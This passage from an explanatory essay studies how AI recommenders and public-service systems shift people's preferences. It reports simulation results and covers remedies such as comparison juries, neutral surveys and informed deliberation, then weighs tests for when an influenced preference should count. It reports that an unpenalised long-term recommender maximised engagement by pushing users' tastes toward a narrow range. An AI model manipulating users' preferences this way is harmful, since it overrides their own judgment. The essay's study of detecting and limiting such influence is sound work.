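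2. Predict how the same users' preferences would develop if they received random items. The random feed stands in for having no recommender.
3. Train the new recommender on the sum of three scores. One judges its items by users' current preferences, one by their initial preferences, and one by the preferences they would have had with the random feed.

A recommender that shifts people's tastes can do well on the first score, but it tends to do worse on the other two. The researchers tested short-sighted recommenders and ones that plan for the long term, with and without the two extra scores.

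| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement and drove users' tastes towards a single part of the possible range. With the penalty, users stayed much closer to their earlier preferences. The researchers call the drop in engagement slight, but the score fell from 7.49 to 5.28, about 30%, which a company would probably notice.

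Those figures use the simulated users' true preferences. A real operator would have only the trained model's estimates, which were least reliable where they mattered most: for the long-term recommender without a penalty, the model estimated a score of 2.05 by random-feed preferences, but the true score was −1.09. The model still ranked the penalised recommender higher overall, so its estimates are better suited to comparing systems than to certifying that one is harmless.

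The simulation also favoured the method, because the researchers built it so that a long-term recommender would gain by manipulating users, and they assumed they knew how users with given preferences choose between items. A random feed is an unusual experience, and people with no feed at all might develop differently. The penalty applies to harmful and welcome changes alike, so it would discourage a recommender from introducing someone to a kind of music she grows to love. Someone also has to set the size of the penalty, which is one more weight. The researchers weighted the three scores equally, but a city would have to ask how many points of service its residents would give up to keep the system from influencing their opinions.

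Later work has clarified the question more than it has improved the method. Carroll and colleagues returned to the problem in 2024 and classed the random-feed comparison as a version of natural shifts, which fails in Derek's case. *Constructive Alignment* keeps the idea of limiting influence relative to a reference policy but adds other conditions, including that people endorse the changes on reflection. It also divides preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. That suggests varying the penalty by layer, since changing what someone wants for lunch deserves less scrutiny than changing what she thinks is fair. Both papers are theoretical, so neither shows how such a penalty would work with real users.

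### Why accurate tracking is no defence

Even if an operator's weights closely match what the public wants, Freedman's limit on tracking error can't show that the operator didn't shape public opinion, because the limit assumes only that the population changes slowly. The model deliberately leaves open whether people have changed their minds or different people have joined, and it doesn't represent who caused the change.

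Suppose a system raises residents' average weight on sustainability by 0.005 a month for five years. A jury with a 12-month window recruits its members from people the system has already influenced, so its estimate follows the shift and is never more than about 0.028 out of date. After five years, the average is 0.30 higher than it would otherwise have been, but the tracking error is as small as it was at the start.

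Tracking is still worth doing, since it at least keeps the system from holding people to old wishes. But the operator also needs to measure how far the exposed population differs from the best available comparison group. It could keep a second jury of unexposed people and see whether the two juries choose the same policy. If they do, the operator doesn't yet have to decide which jury to follow.

In the city, the two groups' weights favor different options. At the exposed residents' weight of 0.267, B scores 61.3 and C scores 57.8, so choosing C would lose 3.5 points. At the unexposed residents' weight of 0.40, B scores 62 and C scores 64.5, so choosing B would lose 2.5 points. B is therefore the safer choice until the city has a reason to prefer one group's answers.

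### What better procedure can and can't fix

The city should also have an independent body run the survey, because the department that operates the service has an interest in hearing that people like it and may be tempted to slant the questions or the sample. Independence doesn't undo any influence that has already happened, and in the feedback model a perfectly honest survey still returns 0.267.

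The questions should describe outcomes without naming the current policy or its weights. A resident choosing between two unlabelled results is less likely to vote for the current policy just because it is familiar, though she may still recognise it, and she has no printed number to anchor her answer. No wording is completely neutral. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research showing that people's stated preferences depended on whether they had to choose, rate or price the options, and that a medical treatment looked better when doctors described it by survival rates instead of death rates. It concludes that asking people about their preferences changes those preferences. The city can at least measure how much the wording affects answers by randomly assigning residents different versions of the questions.

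Recording reasons helps distinguish a resident who has given up hope of energy savings from one who has compared the costs and prefers to spend the money elsewhere. The first might answer differently if she learned that policy C was feasible. But people also invent reasons to fit what they already do. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their original preference was weak. If the system is a chatbot, it may have supplied the reasons itself.

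The city could go further with informed deliberation, in which a random sample of residents spends a weekend hearing about all three policies, including from people who have lived under something like C elsewhere, before giving their weights. This is probably the best remedy for lowered expectations. But whoever picks the speakers gains influence, and after the weekend the participants no longer think like the public they were drawn from. The city should publish the participants' weights beside those from an ordinary survey and explain any gap.

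Surveying people who left can correct for departures. In the earlier example, departures alone lowered the average weight on sustainability from 0.20 to 0.183. Those who left were a tenth of the original population and gave it an average weight of 0.35, so including their answers in that proportion restores the 0.20. But many of them will be hard to find, and some left for unrelated reasons, such as a new job or to be near family. They also have a weaker claim to decide how the city is run now that they live elsewhere, so their answers are more useful as a warning than as part of the official weights.

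Finally, the city could limit how far one survey may move the weights. This would protect against a manipulated survey or a passing mood, but it treats all change alike. With a limit of 0.03 per survey and a survey every two years, the city in the feedback model would take ten years to reach policy C instead of eight. A system that shifted opinion by 0.02 between surveys would never reach the limit, but would move the weight by 0.20 after ten surveys. A limit on the total distance from the comparison group would be more useful, particularly if exceeding it led to an investigation rather than an automatic refusal.

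### When a changed preference should count

These measures help detect influence. Whether an influenced preference deserves weight is a moral question, and the proposed tests give different results.

One test is whether people endorse the change afterwards. Carroll and colleagues attribute a version to L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein, who hold that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own later judgment. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that the nudge may have corrupted that judgment, as it does Bob's. Requiring informed endorsement is better because people would first learn how the system changed them and what the alternatives were. But they would still assess that information with their changed minds, and a committed conspiracy theorist may treat an honest explanation as part of the plot.

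Another test is whether the earlier self would have agreed to the change. This protects Bob, who originally hated the idea, but it also prevents growth that people can't appreciate in advance, such as acquiring a taste for difficult books. It can hold people to wishes they have since dropped. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to ignore that instruction and order some. Both requests are sincere. Pettigrew's proposal requires people to approve before and after the change. Unambiguous desirability extends that requirement to every self a person might become. Both proposals tend to permit very little.

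A third approach counts a change unless it came about through manipulation, such as deceiving people or exploiting an addiction. This fits most people's sense of what is wrong with Bob's case, but it helps little when nobody intended the change. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* points out that ranking systems can shape people's habits without anyone seeking a harmful result, even when the user and the system are pursuing apparently reasonable goals. The residents who got used to policy A weren't manipulated, yet their answers depend on which policy happened to come first.

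The last test is whether the process was fair, meaning that people could hear criticism of the service, learn about alternatives and opt out. This test suits public decisions because outsiders can check those conditions without knowing what anyone privately thinks. However, a fair process can approve preferences formed under unfair conditions. *Constructive Alignment* cites feminist and critical race scholars who argue that inequality shapes what people want from work, care and authority, so existing preferences can't be taken at face value. A tenant who has never had much say over her home may ask for little autonomy even in the most open consultation.

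For a public service, habituation is likely to be the most common case, and the tests give different results for it. Residents who are used to even treatment endorse it now, and nobody manipulated them, but they might not have agreed to it earlier. Whether the process was fair depends on how much they heard about the alternatives. A city that relies on one test should say which one and why. For a service people can leave and criticise, requiring both a fair process and informed endorsement seems most workable, because the city can arrange both. A system that adapts to each user in private needs a stricter rule, since nobody else sees what it is doing.

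### Influence that people ask for

An operator need not eliminate all influence on people's preferences. People go to a tutor or a therapist to change, and public health campaigns try to make smoking less appealing. Carroll and colleagues accept that beneficial influence may be the main point of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. An objective that forbids any change in preferences would make such systems useless.

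In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence its users. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias, though they disagreed about which way the bias ran. The other 82% wouldn't necessarily welcome influence. Respondents also attached conditions to some of their other preferences, such as that an AI should never sound human unless someone asks it to. They may likewise welcome influence they have requested and object to it otherwise.

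The city could ask residents directly whether they want the service to encourage energy saving, by what means, and for how long, instead of inferring from their weights whether they would accept being influenced. Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation that their formal model does not explicitly represent such preferences about one's own future preferences. If residents said yes, that would justify a campaign with a stated aim and an easy way to opt out.

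If residents approve a campaign to change their priorities, the city shouldn't count the campaign's results as fresh support for it. Suppose residents' weight on sustainability is 0.20 when they approve the campaign, and two years later it is 0.30 because the campaign worked. If the city uses the 0.30 to authorise a bigger campaign, and repeats this every two years, it will end up using the original consent to justify far more than anyone agreed to. The city should base each extension on answers from people the campaign hasn't reached, or tell residents how far the campaign has already moved them and then ask again whether they approve of it.
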